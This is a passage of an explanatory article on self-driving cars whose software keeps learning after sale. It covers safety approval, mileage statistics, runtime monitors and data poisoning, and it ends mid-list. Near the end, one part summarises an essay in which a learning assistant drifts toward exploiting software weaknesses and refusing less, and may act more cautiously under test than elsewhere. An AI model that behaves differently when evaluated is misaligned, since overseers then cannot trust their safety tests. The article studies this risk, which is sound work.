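# Self-learning AI in self-driving cars and other safety-critical systems, and the risk of data poisoning

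## What does it mean for a self-driving car to learn after it is sold?

A self-driving car uses machine-learned software to recognise its surroundings, predict what other road users will do and choose a path. Engineers train this software by having a computer adjust a mathematical model until its answers match a large collection of recorded examples, rather than by writing rules such as "a red octagon means stop". Training can end before the car is sold, leaving the model fixed, or continue in some form afterwards. A car that goes on learning may cope better with roads and weather that its makers never recorded. But anyone who can influence the data it learns from also gains some influence over how it drives. Deliberately corrupting that data is called data poisoning.

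A car is a safety-critical system, which the glossary of the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025) defines as one that directly affects the safety, health and welfare of the public, and whose failure could cause serious harm. The Forum's list of harms ranges from privacy breaches and financial loss to serious injury and death, which matter most here. A film recommender can learn from its mistakes with almost no harm to anyone, but a car that learns about stop signs from its mistakes in traffic could injure or kill people.

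### Training, parameters and use

Take a traffic-sign classifier, a model that receives a small camera image of a sign and names its type. Suppose it knows three types: stop, give way and a 30 km/h limit. The model contains numbers called parameters, or weights, often millions of them, and the computer combines these with the pixel values through a long chain of simple operations. The result is three scores, one for each type of sign. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities:

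p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Here z_k is the score for type k. Scores of 2.0, 1.0 and 0.1 give 66% for stop, 24% for give way and 10% for the speed limit.

Training needs images with labels, meaning that a person or another program has attached the right answer to each. For every image the computer calculates a loss, −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the labelled answer. The loss is zero when p is 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The computer then works out, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and shifts the parameter in the direction that lowers it:

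θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L

θ stands for all the parameters together, L for the loss, ∇L for the list of slopes (the gradient) and η for the size of the step. Suppose, to keep the sums small, that training adjusts only three parameters, a constant added to each score. With the label "stop" and a step size of 1, the scores become 2.34, 0.76 and 0.00, and the probability of stop rises from 66% to 77%. Real training takes far smaller steps over all the parameters and repeats them for a great many images.

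The update rule works the same way when the label is wrong, because it uses only the image and the label and cannot check them against the sign in the street. If the image of the stop sign had been labeled "speed limit", that single step would have lowered the probability of "stop" from 66% to 44%.

Using the finished model, which engineers call inference, involves only the first half of this procedure. The car's computer converts an image into probabilities but does not compute a loss or change the parameters, no matter how many signs the car reads. A company can therefore truthfully claim that its cars process data on board even if the models in those cars never learn from it.

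Any further training, however slight, produces a different function. *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) argues that fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts an existing model to a particular task, makes earlier proofs and validations obsolete because it modifies the weights. The paper gives traffic-sign recognition as an example of a system that needs to be assessed in its final form.

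### Five arrangements that people call "self-learning"

In the simplest arrangement, the car does not learn after release. It uses a frozen model, which is a trained model whose parameters do not change while it is in use. If the sign classifier misreads an image of a faded stop sign on Monday, it will misread the same image on Friday.

In fleet learning, the model in each car stays frozen, and the developer replaces it from time to time. Suppose a town puts up stop signs with an unusual reflective border, and the classifier misses them. Drivers brake, and some of the cars upload short recordings of what happened. The developer selects the useful clips, labels them, retrains the model on its own computers, tests it and sends it out as a new frozen model. Every car with the new release can recognize the signs, including cars that have never been near the town. In a variant called federated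 learning, the cars calculate parameter changes themselves, and a central server averages them into a shared model, which the developer can still test before release.

With online learning, the car runs the update rule itself on new data while in service. Labelling that data is the hard part, since nobody sits in the car naming signs. The software has to infer the right answer from the driver's braking, a map, or its own clearer view of the same sign a few seconds later. For example, a confident reading at 15 metres can serve as the label for the blurred image at 80 metres. All of these sources can mislead, though. If a driver brakes for a pedestrian beside a speed-limit sign, the software may treat the braking as evidence that the sign is a stop sign.

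Test-time adaptation uses no labels. It adjusts part of a model using the inputs that arrive during use, for example to suit fog or a replacement camera. Many neural networks rescale their internal signals with averages recorded during training, and fog shifts the real averages away from the recorded ones. One family of methods recalculates the averages from the last few images. Other methods also adjust a small share of the parameters to make the model's answers more confident. Because these methods have no labels to check the answers against, they can make the model more confident in wrong answers as well as right ones.

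The last arrangement is much older than neural networks in cars. An engine controller estimates how much fuel to inject, reads an oxygen sensor in the exhaust, and stores a correction (the fuel trim) if the mixture is too lean or too rich. The correction might be 4% more fuel than the factory value. Engineers set limits on the correction in advance, and reaching a limit indicates a fault. A cruise control that learns a driver's preferred following distance, between a shortest and a longest permitted gap, works the same way. This narrow adaptation adjusts only a few bounded values and does not change the sign classifier.

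| Arrangement | Who supplies the data | Who checks a change before it takes effect | Can two cars of one model come to differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model | The developer, before release | The developer and, where the law requires it, an authority | No, if software version and hardware match |
| Fleet learning | Many cars; the developer selects and labels | The developer and any authority, at each release | Only while they run different releases |
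| Online learning | The individual car on its own trips | Usually no person; automatic limits at best | Yes, and the gap can widen with every trip |
| Test-time adaptation | The individual car's recent inputs, without labels | No person; automatic limits at best | Yes, until the system resets |
| Narrow adaptation | The car's own sensors or its driver | Engineers check the permitted range beforehand | Yes, within that range |

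The condition about matching software versions matters in practice. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, examined Tesla's driver-assistance system for more than a year and a half before approving it in 2026, and it warns that the European and American versions are not comparable. So two cars of the same model can behave differently in Europe and America even though neither has learned anything since it left the factory.

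### Why fixed parameters do not guarantee fixed behaviour

A frozen model is a fixed function, but a fixed function still gives different outputs for different inputs, and the camera image is only one input among several. The dependence looks like this:

action = f_θ(x, m, s, h)

In this expression, x is the current sensor data, m the map, s the settings and h whatever the system has stored from earlier. Freezing keeps θ constant but does not affect the rest. Ullrich and colleagues make the same distinction between data at development time, which shapes the weights, and data at runtime, which influences what the system does with those weights. They point to transformers, which weigh the parts of their input against one another, and recurrent networks, which carry a short-term record from one moment to the next.

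Maps are the clearest case. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, describes its detailed maps as another input alongside the sensors. It says they help most in poor visibility and on complicated roads, and that a system updates them continuously. If a branch half hides a stop sign and the classifier gives the sign only a 40% probability, a map that records a stop line at that junction could tip the decision towards braking. If someone removed that entry from the map, the same car with the same parameters might drive through.

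Settings change a car's behavior more directly, so the same network can make different lane choices on the same road. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver remains responsible. Owners can choose how it treats carpool lanes, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026). "Yes" makes the car use these lanes wherever they exist, "No" forbids them, and "Auto" lets the car use its cabin camera to help judge whether it qualifies.

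The manufacturer can change a limit too. In November 2026 RDW approved a package of changes that Tesla had requested. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reported that one of them caps how far the European system may exceed the speed limit at 10%, down from 50%. Taken at face value, those percentages lower the system's maximum speed on a 50 km/h street from 75 to 55 km/h. A sign classifier would read the sign the same way before and after. Tesla may have altered other parts of the software in the same package, but this kind of change needs no retraining.

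Stored memory can matter as much as retraining. The best recent measurement comes from a field far from driving. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested AI agents on 97 simulated banking-service tasks. The underlying language model stayed frozen, but the agent had an external store of short written rules. After each attempt, the agent was told whether it had succeeded and wrote down a lesson that it could look up next time. With only this feedback, the success rate of one model, Mistral Large, rose to 1.6 times its baseline. When the agent also received the correct solution after a failure, the rate reached 2.6 times the baseline, and the agent solved 22 of the 84 tasks it had never solved without memory.

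All three researchers work for the company that makes the memory system, and the feedback in their experiment was always accurate, unlike feedback on the road. A text agent that looks up rules is also very different from a network that steers. But the experiment does show that a system with completely frozen weights can behave very differently after a period in service. As a precaution that also applies to other systems, the researchers let the agent save lessons only after a task had ended and the result had been judged, so that it did not store its own confident mistakes as facts.

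The software around a model also affects how a car drives. Waymo runs a separate validation layer in the car that checks each proposed path against physical constraints and traffic laws, and blocks paths that break a limit or risk a collision. Engineers could change how the car drives by changing one of those limits, without changing the network that proposes the paths.

An investigator who wants to reproduce what a car did at a junction therefore needs the map version, the settings, the stored memory and the version of every component that can override the model, as well as the parameter file. Even these may not be enough if the software uses randomness to choose a path. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of safety evidence for European approval, describes the system's path as the product of a "continuous probabilistic optimization", which leaves unclear whether the same recorded scene always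 produces the same path.

### What Waymo and Tesla say about their cars

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the more complete description, which has two loops. In the inner loop, the driving model practises in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for its actions. In the outer loop, a second model, the Critic, searches the fleet's driving on real roads for poor behaviour. Waymo then generates better alternatives to that behaviour, trains the driving model on them and tests the result in simulation. It releases the new version to the cars only after using its safety framework to confirm "the absence of unreasonable risk".

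Large "teacher" models do much of the learning, and Waymo condenses them into smaller "student" models that can run in a vehicle. In the August 2026 account, fleet learning follows the same order: Waymo collects data, labels it, retrains the models, and validates them before release. Much of the data now comes from the cars' own driving, since Waymo's driverless mileage far exceeds the human-driven mileage it used to rely on.

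In its promotional language, Waymo (2024) says that its AI models can learn and improve "with every mile" its vehicles drive. This is true in the sense that every mile may add to the training data, but it does not mean that a taxi finishes its shift with different parameters. Waymo never states outright in either of its longer accounts that the parameters in a vehicle stay fixed between releases, but testing each improved version before deployment would make little sense if the cars changed their own models in the meantime. Both accounts are the company's own, and neither includes outside confirmation that Waymo follows the procedure it describes.

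"When one car learns something, they all learn it," Elon Musk told reporters in October 2015, according to Fortune's *How Tesla Autopilot Learns* (2015). He described each driver as an "expert trainer". Under fleet learning, a car that meets an unfamiliar sign may record it, but doesn't learn from it at the time. If Tesla uses the recording to improve its model, that car gets the improved model through the same kind of release as the others.

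Tesla's more formal documents fit this reading. According to Tesla's *Customer Privacy Notice*, the car by default processes the camera data it needs to recognise lane lines, street signs and traffic lights without sending them anywhere, and Tesla needs the owner's consent before it receives camera recordings for fleet learning. The processing in the car is inference, while the recordings are collected as training data. According to *Tesla Full Self Driving Supervised het mag nu in Nederland*, from the Dutch motoring site AutoRAI, the car's own computer does the analysis, and fleet learning improves the system through wireless software updates. Tesla likewise attributes improvement to updates in *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, where it promises that the car will "continuously improve with future software updates".

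Reuters' *Dutch regulator to seek EU approval for Tesla's self-driving software* reported in April 2026 that Tesla must check any software update to the system with RDW, the Dutch regulator, ahead of time. This is firmer evidence than a product page because it comes from RDW's head of type approvals. It shows how new software reaches Dutch cars, but leaves open whether anything inside a car adapts between updates.

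Tesla's plans for personal driving styles make that gap important. On 17 June 2026 Musk announced that upcoming releases would remember where a driver likes to park at home, at the office or at a school, in a post that LatestLY's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Update* (2026) reproduces. In July he told an owner who had complained that the car kept leaving the carpool lane or the fast lane too early that cars would come to remember each driver's interventions and adjust to individual preferences. If this works as he described, two Teslas with the same software version will drive differently because of what their owners did.

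Musk did not explain the mechanism, and commentators have given incompatible accounts of it. IT之家 wrote that the neural network itself would learn each owner's habits, which would amount to online learning if it took place in the car. The Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), in *特斯拉FSD新能力曝光*, expected a light layer of preferences on top of a shared base model that can already drive. That would be closer to stored memory or narrow adaptation. The motoring journalist 赵 (2026), in *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了*, more cautiously noted that Tesla had not disclosed whether the learning would take place in the car or in the cloud, whether several drivers of one car would get separate profiles, or when the feature would arrive.

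The parking feature could be mostly a list of locations, each with a preferred space and direction of entry, and the network could treat an entry as one more destination. Lane choice is harder to reduce to a list, because "stay in the fast lane longer" depends on traffic, speed and the distance to the next exit. Tesla could still handle it with one bounded number, such as how far before an exit the car may move over, or it could train a small set of extra parameters for each driver. Training parameters for each driver would raise nearly all the questions that online learning raises, even if the shared network stayed frozen. Tesla could settle the matter by stating which numbers change, where the computation runs, what limits apply and whether an owner can reset the car to its released state. Musk gave none of those details in his June and July remarks.

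## Why does safety approval depend on behaviour that stays fixed?

It matters greatly to the authority approving the car whether Tesla's personal driving styles would alter a stored list or a network's parameters. Approval rests on evidence, much of it from tests, and a test result applies to the software the car was running at the time. Rueß and Burton (2022) point out in *Safe AI* that under standards such as ISO 26262, which deals with electronic faults in cars, developers are expected to specify and verify a system's correct behaviour completely before it goes into operation. They find it unclear whether such standards can apply to a system that keeps adapting to its experience in operation.

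### From a test result to a claim about a car

Suppose the sign classifier correctly identifies 99,900 of 100,000 test images. The developer can infer from this how it will perform on new images only if the test images resemble those on the road and the classifier in use is the same one that was tested.

A change in the parameters breaks the second condition, and it can alter the output for inputs quite unlike the example that prompted it. The earlier training step on one image of a stop sign raised the score for stop by 0.34 on every image, and lowered the scores for give way by 0.24 and the speed limit by 0.10. Suppose a dirty 30 km/h sign had scored 1.0 for stop, 0.2 for give way and 1.3 for the speed limit. Before the step, the classifier identified it correctly, giving 48% to the speed limit and 36% to stop. After the step, it gives 47% to stop and 41% to the speed limit, so the car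 might brake hard in moving traffic. This happens even though the label in the training step was correct and the step improved the model on the image it used.

The model would still give the same answer for most images after such a small step. But the developer cannot tell which answers will change without running the images through the model again, and nobody can test every image that a car's cameras might capture on the road.

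When engineers compare two versions of a handwritten program, they can see that, say, the minimum following gap has gone from 2.0 to 1.8 seconds. They can then find and retest every function that uses this number. If they compare two versions of a learned model's parameter file, they see millions of numbers that have each moved slightly. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) contrast machine learning with established practice, in which engineers change a safety-critical system as little as possible and document each change clearly. They write that machine learning encourages frequent change and leaves no documentation of the changes that could directly support verification. A developer can keep the training data and the settings of each training run, but these records don't list the situations in which the car will now act differently.

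The old evidence therefore does not automatically apply to the new version. The new version may well be safer, but anyone who uses the old tests to show this needs an extra premise linking the two versions, and evidence for that premise. *Closing the gaps* (Burton and McDermid, 2023) treats this as part of "assurance uncertainty", which includes doubt about whether a safety argument stays valid as the system, its surroundings and society's idea of a tolerable risk change.

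### When every car has its own model

In type approval, an authority certifies a vehicle design before the maker sells cars built to it. The authority examines a few cars and draws a conclusion about all of them, which works because cars built to one design are alike in the respects that matter. If each car rewrites its own parameters, then after its first trips it may no longer run the model that the authority examined.

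A taxi fleet would lose most of its test evidence for each model if its cars stopped sharing the same one. Waymo had more than 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Alphabet’s Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone*, and has reported driving over 4 million miles a week, or roughly 1,300 miles per car. All 4 million miles test the same software while the cars share a frozen model. If every car learned separately, each model would be tested on only about 1,300 miles a week, and it would have changed by the following week.

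A manufacturer could ask the authority to certify the learning procedure instead of any particular model. The fleet's combined miles would then show how safely cars that learn this way drive on average. But an average can hide a few cars that have learned something dangerous, and it does not reliably predict how the cars will drive if they later learn from different roads or tampered data.

Continued learning also makes crashes harder to investigate. Suppose a car drives through a stop sign and then keeps learning for several hours. The parameters it used when it misread the sign will be gone unless it saved them. A model with 100 million parameters, at four bytes each, takes up 400 megabytes, so a car that saved a full copy after every small update would soon run out of storage. It could instead save its training inputs so that engineers could repeat the updates, but that works only if they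 can reproduce the computation exactly, including the random choices and the rounding.

To recall cars, a manufacturer must identify which ones have the fault. If the fault is in a frozen release, every car running that release needs the correction. The version number at delivery is much less useful for identifying faulty cars when each car has learned separately since then. Engineers would have to test each car for the fault, or replace the learned parameters in all of them and lose anything useful the cars had learned.

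### How many miles a safety claim needs

Deaths are so rare per mile that the statistics make the cost of a changed version especially clear. Suppose a version of the software has a probability r of a fatal event in any one mile, the same for every mile and independent from mile to mile. The chance of driving n miles without a fatal event is:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

The higher the rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a record this clean would have had only a 5% chance of occurring:

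e^(−rn) = 0.05, so rn = ln 20 ≈ 3 and r ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. At this level of confidence, driving 3 million miles without a fatal event shows at most that such events occur less than once per million miles.

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the American research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. They used the formula C = 1 − R^n, where C is the confidence level, n is the number of miles driven without a death, and R = 1 − r is the chance of driving one mile safely if r is the death rate per mile. Their benchmark was the American road death rate for 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence, dividing ln 20 by that rate gives 275 million miles without a death. A hundred test cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years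 to cover that distance.

A perfect record of that length would show only that the cars are probably no deadlier than the average human driver. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring a death rate of this size to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. If the cars were 20% safer than people, a study would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before putting the cars on sale.

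The benchmark has hardly changed since. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025, so the required distance is 272 million miles. FOX 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports an early federal estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which would raise the distance to 294 million miles.

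Fleets, however, have grown enormously. Kalra and Paddock knew of no fleet as large as 100 vehicles when they wrote. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with no one at the wheel, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026). In late October, the chief executive of Alphabet, its parent company, put the total above 300 million, according to 观点新媒体's *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (2026). In mileage alone, a driverless fleet has now passed a threshold that looked almost unreachable ten years ago.

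Mileage alone does not establish the claim, because the 3/n bound applies only if no one died. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with "serious injury or worse" than human drivers would have had, but that category combines deaths with serious injuries, and the calculation requires a count of deaths alone. One death would raise the factor of 3 to about 4.7 and the required mileage to 431 million miles. Two deaths would raise the required mileage to 572 million.

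The benchmark can also be disputed. The national rate covers country roads, motorcyclists and drunk drivers, but Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has already mapped, according to analysts cited by Quartz (2026). Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates that unimpaired drivers go perhaps 200 million miles between deaths, according to Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*. To show that it is as safe as those drivers, a fleet would need to drive about 600 million miles without a death.

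### What a monthly update does to the claim

All these calculations assume that the same driver drove every mile. Waymo's 300 million miles were driven by a series of software releases, each in effect a different driver. Koopman (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, listed this first among his problems with the RAND calculation, because every software update, perhaps every week, "potentially invalidates previous experience".

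El Español reported that Waymo adds about 50 million miles a quarter. If a fleet of that size replaced its software once a month, and miles driven on one version didn't count towards the next, each version would collect nearly 17 million miles. The table gives the highest death rate that would still be possible, at 95% confidence, if there were no deaths.

| Time without a software change | Miles driven | Upper bound, deaths per 100 million miles | Compared with the US rate for 2025 |
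|---|---|---|---|
| One week | 4 million | 75 | 68 times |
| One month | 16.7 million | 18 | 16 times |
| One year | 200 million | 1.5 | 1.4 times |
| Sixteen months | 272 million | 1.1 | Equal |

A version five times as deadly as the average American driver would still have a 40% chance of killing no one in its month. The company would then add that month without deaths to its record, and the next version would start with no record of its own.

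Less severe crashes are common enough to measure within the month. El Español reports that Waymo's cars have 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Over 16.7 million miles, that is about 11 crashes instead of 63, a difference far too large to be due to chance. A monthly version could therefore show a good record on injuries overall, but that record would not establish its rate of fatal crashes. A new fault that caused one fatal high-speed crash every 20 million miles would hardly change the injury count, yet it would make the car several times as deadly as the average driver.

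Adding the months together restores the large total of miles, but it assumes that no update made the car more dangerous. Koopman writes "potentially", which allows that this assumption could be true. It is difficult to find evidence for it that takes less work than driving the miles again.

### Can confidence pass from one version to the next?

One promising shortcut uses a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that watches the learned driving software, the controller, and brakes if a crash seems close. Engineers can then split the crash rate into two parts:

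crash rate = rate at which the controller creates dangerous situations × (1 − coverage)

Coverage is the share of dangerous situations that the monitor resolves. If the controller creates a dangerous situation every 10,000 miles and the monitor resolves 99% of them, the car crashes once per million miles. The monitor does not learn. If its coverage stayed at 99% whatever the controller did, engineers could measure it thoroughly once and remeasure only the controller after each retraining. Much of the evidence would then carry over to the new version.

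Terrosi and colleagues tested whether coverage stays the same. They trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator by trial and reward, and saved five versions during training, C1 to C5. Their monitor used a laser sensor and conventional, non-learned software to detect obstacles and trigger emergency braking. Each version drove 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 routes, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

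The controller first drove each scenario without the monitor, until it crashed or arrived. The researchers then replayed the same trip with the monitor watching, and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the recorded crash. Replaying the trip mattered, because an early false alarm would have slowed the car and it might never have met the same danger. Coverage was the number of crashes that the monitor prevented divided by the number that the controller caused alone. These are the results with twice the normal number of vehicles on the road:

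| Controller version | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.96 | 71% | 0.28 |
| C2 | 0.69 | 75% | 0.17 |
| C3 | 0.76 | 71% | 0.22 |
| C4 | 0.79 | 73% | 0.21 |
| C5 | 0.51 | 60% | 0.20 |

The monitor made every version safer. But C5, which had 26% fewer crashes than C2 when each drove alone, had 18% more once the monitor was active. More training had taught the controller to handle many of the situations the monitor used to catch, and a larger share of the remaining ones were too hard for the monitor. An engineer who combined C5's crash rate without the monitor and the monitor's coverage measured on C2 would have predicted 0.107 crashes per kilometre, averaged over all four traffic levels. The simulated car had 0.174, so the prediction was 39% too low.

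The experiment was deliberately simple. The researchers stopped the training early, and even C5 crashed every two to four kilometres by itself. All five versions came from one training run, and the monitor could prevent crashes but could not cause one, for example by braking so hard that another car ran into the car it was protecting. The researchers say the result proves that the effect exists, but does not show whether it is common or rare in real cars. Proof that it exists is enough to defeat a safety argument that assumes constant coverage without checking. They advise testing the controller and the monitor together after every change to the learned part, which takes much more work than testing them separately. Waymo's validation layer, which blocks unsafe paths, does a similar job to this monitor, so the same advice would seem to apply whenever the company retrains the model that proposes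 the paths.

### Evaluations that go out of date

Researchers who study language models have reached a similar position. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) starts from the usual process, in which a developer trains a model, freezes it, evaluates it and then releases it. The evaluation is useful to users because they receive the same frozen model that the evaluators tested. If the model keeps learning from its users, it will differ from the tested model soon after release, without any single moment at which a new version begins.

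The essay follows an imaginary programming assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from its users. Security researchers discuss software weaknesses with it, and it becomes better at exploiting them. Other users object when it refuses a request, many with a legitimate reason, so it gradually learns to refuse less often. These changes happen without anyone attacking the system. A car could change in a similar way. If drivers often press the accelerator when the car slows for a pedestrian who turns out to be waiting at the kerb, a car that learned from those corrections might start slowing later for all pedestrians, including those about to step out.

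The Initiative warns that repeated testing can be misleading, because a system that learns from everything it encounters also learns from the tests and may come to behave more cautiously under test conditions than elsewhere. The Initiative's suggested remedies include keeping detailed logs of what the system has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that stay fixed, and limiting how far a system may drift before someone has to evaluate it again. It regards none of these remedies as fully developed.

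The drift limit depends heavily on what one measures. In the sign example, no score moved by more than 0.34, yet the classification still changed from speed-limit sign to stop sign. A limit on parameter changes would have to be extremely tight to rule that out, while a limit on behaviour changes requires the tests that the limit was supposed to make unnecessary. The Initiative's argument is about language models and includes no measurements, and the Initiative acknowledges that the leading models do not yet learn this way at scale. Its central point needs little adjustment for cars, since it depends only on a difference between the tested model and the model in use.

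### Frozen networks are not fully verified either

A defender of online learning can object that frozen models fail this standard too. In support, they could cite Rueß and Burton, who note that the training data may not represent the road, the training procedure is partly random, and a network can respond unpredictably to small changes in its input. Burton and McDermid discuss ISO 21448, a car standard for hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system is not good enough for the situation. It allows some unknown dangerous conditions to remain, provided developers argue that these are sufficiently unlikely. According to Burton and McDermid, it gives no guidance on setting a numerical limit.

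The objection is correct about verification, and a model is not safe just because it is frozen. But fixed behaviour is useful even without complete verification, because an incomplete test still puts a bound on the failure rate of the version tested, and more miles tighten that bound. When a frozen model fails, engineers can replay the failure, search for others like it and check the correction against the same recording. A model that changes between tests loses most of these advantages. Its miles no longer add up to a bound on any one version, and each change can introduce faults that earlier tests could not have found.

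Evidence about a frozen model still goes out of date when the environment where the cars drive changes. Koopman's list also includes this continual change. A city may rearrange its junctions, or electric scooters may fill its cycle lanes, and a death rate measured earlier may no longer hold even though the model's parameters are the same.

### Central updates change the cars too

If every release sets the mileage count back to zero, fleet learning is largely open to the same criticism as online learning where deaths are concerned. At Waymo's scale, a version replaced every month never collects enough miles to support a claim about its own death rate, and the company has to decide on the release before the version has carried any passengers. Waymo describes its crash statistics as "retrospective validation" and says it evaluates readiness by a separate method. The case for a new release therefore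 has to rest on simulation, selected test scenarios and engineering argument. Kalra and Paddock recommended such methods in 2016 but warned that uncertainty would remain. They also wanted regulators to plan from the start for pilot schemes and regular reviews, and to adjust the safety requirements as evidence came in.

But with fleet learning, the developer can run each new version through every test the old one passed before releasing it, and hold it back if it fails. If trouble appears later, the developer can return the whole fleet to the previous release. Between releases, all the cars contribute to one record, so even a month's driving is enough to reveal a marked rise in injury crashes. A single car driving 1,300 miles a week would not provide enough data to do this.

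How much freezing a model between releases helps depends on how often the developer releases new models and how thoroughly it tests them. If a company released a new model every night after an hour of automatic checks, it would know little more about how its cars would drive the next day than if they had learned on their own, even though each model was frozen.

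## Without an attacker, is a driving model safer frozen or learning?

When a developer tests every release thoroughly, its cars keep driving with the old model, and whatever faults it has, while engineers collect recordings, retrain and test. Supporters of letting cars learn in service argue that this delay can cause harm, while opponents argue that new training can damage a model that already drives well, even when nobody has tampered with the data.

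### What happens to a frozen model when the roads change

The changes that put test evidence out of date can also make a frozen model perform worse. For example, a manufacturer might start selling a van with an unusual outline, or a stone might chip the glass in front of a camera. Researchers call this distribution shift, meaning a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which it operates.

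A shift in conditions can greatly raise the sign classifier's error rate. Suppose it misreads 0.1% of clean signs and 5% of snow-covered ones, and that 1% of the test images contain snow. Its error rate in the test is 0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 5%, or about 0.15%. In a week when snow covers 40% of the signs, the rate is 0.6 × 0.1% + 0.4 × 5%, or 2.06%, nearly fourteen times as high, even though the classifier is as accurate on each kind of sign as before. The right answer can also change while the picture stays the same. If a country lowers the speed limit that applies beyond a town sign, a model trained on older drives will recognise the sign but drive too fast, because it learned the old limit.

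Other faults are present from the day of release and last until the next release. In 2025 some of Waymo's taxis slowed or stopped for school buses that were letting children on or off, then drove past them. According to *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations*, Waymo's recall covered software from the 20 August release up to the 5 November release, eleven weeks later. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls, Updates Software for Over 3000 Vehicles, US Regulator Says* (2025) reports that the recall covered 3,067 cars and that Waymo had updated all of them by 17 November. By then, officials in Texas had counted at least 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year.

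Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Austin's school district told the federal regulator of five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated its software to resolve the issue. By late January the district had documented 23 incidents, and its spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that violations had continued after the December recall.

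This case supports the complaint about waiting, but it is weak evidence for cars that learn on their own. The range of recalled versions suggests that the August release introduced the fault, so one update may have caused the problem that a later update had to fix. Also, a taxi that passed a stopped bus without hitting anyone finished its trip normally, and nothing in its own experience showed that the manoeuvre was a mistake. The school district had that evidence from cameras on its buses.

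### The argument that deployed systems should never stop learning

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) make the general case against freezing in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that rates the result, and adjusts its behaviour to earn more reward. The rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. Developers usually train the policy and freeze it before release, a practice the three researchers call "train-then-fix".

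They identify four ways in which the world comes to differ from the training conditions after release. The program's own actions change its surroundings. For instance, if driverless taxis always give way, other drivers may learn to cut in front of them. The surroundings also change for outside reasons, such as the seasons or worn parts. People change what they want from the program, perhaps because of a new law. And the program meets situations unlike anything in its training, because the world is far more varied than any finite set of examples.

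The argument rests on two premises. The first is that no policy the program could represent, or could find with the time and computing power available, is best everywhere. The second is that the program still receives a reward after release that measures its performance. If both are true, a program that stops learning wastes information that could improve it. Behdin and her co-authors call this situation "measurable deployment". They accept that learning is pointless for a draughts program that already plays perfectly, because the first premise is false in that case.

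They also consider the objection that a frozen policy is safer because its developers can test it exhaustively. They reply that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative", because such policies either get dangerously worse or need people to intervene, and both carry risks.

The paper's experiment uses a simulated pendulum that a motor must swing upright while rust gradually stiffens the joint. One program learned continually for 250,000 steps. The researchers saved its policy every 30,000 steps and ran the saved versions without further learning. When the pendulum did not rust, these frozen versions did as well as the continual learner once it had mastered the task. They fell behind on the rusting pendulum because they had not learned to apply the larger forces that the stiffer joint required.

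The practical evidence comes from two commercial systems. Cursor releases a new version of Tab, which suggests code to programmers, and collects data on it every 1.5 to 2 hours. The company reported that with the new method, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Lyft let its system for matching drivers with passengers learn from each day's rides, and attributed more than $30 million in extra annual revenue to the change. Before introducing it everywhere, Lyft ran long trials, alternating between the old and new policies.

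These results concern convenience and revenue, and Behdin and colleagues report no measurement showing that a learning system caused less physical harm than a frozen one. Mistakes in these examples also carry little physical risk, since a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion and a fallen pendulum injures nobody. Cursor sends out new versions of a shared model, so its success is better evidence for very fast fleet learning than for devices that each update their own parameters.

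The paper limits its claim to cases where a trustworthy reward exists, and mentions that a failing sensor could corrupt it. A car gets plenty of feedback about comfort and progress but very little about rare, deadly risks. A reward based on comfort and progress might even have favoured driving past the school bus, since the passenger arrived sooner and nobody was hurt. The second premise is therefore much harder to satisfy on the road than in a code editor.

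### How much adaptation helps in driving tests

Test-time adaptation needs no outside reward because it uses signals that the car can calculate itself. Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, tested it on six models that plan a path from sensor data. They added severe artificial noise to the images in recorded drives from the nuScenes dataset. With this noise, the collision rate (the share of planned paths that would have hit something) rose in all six models and more than tripled in five.

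Their method repeats four steps while the car drives:

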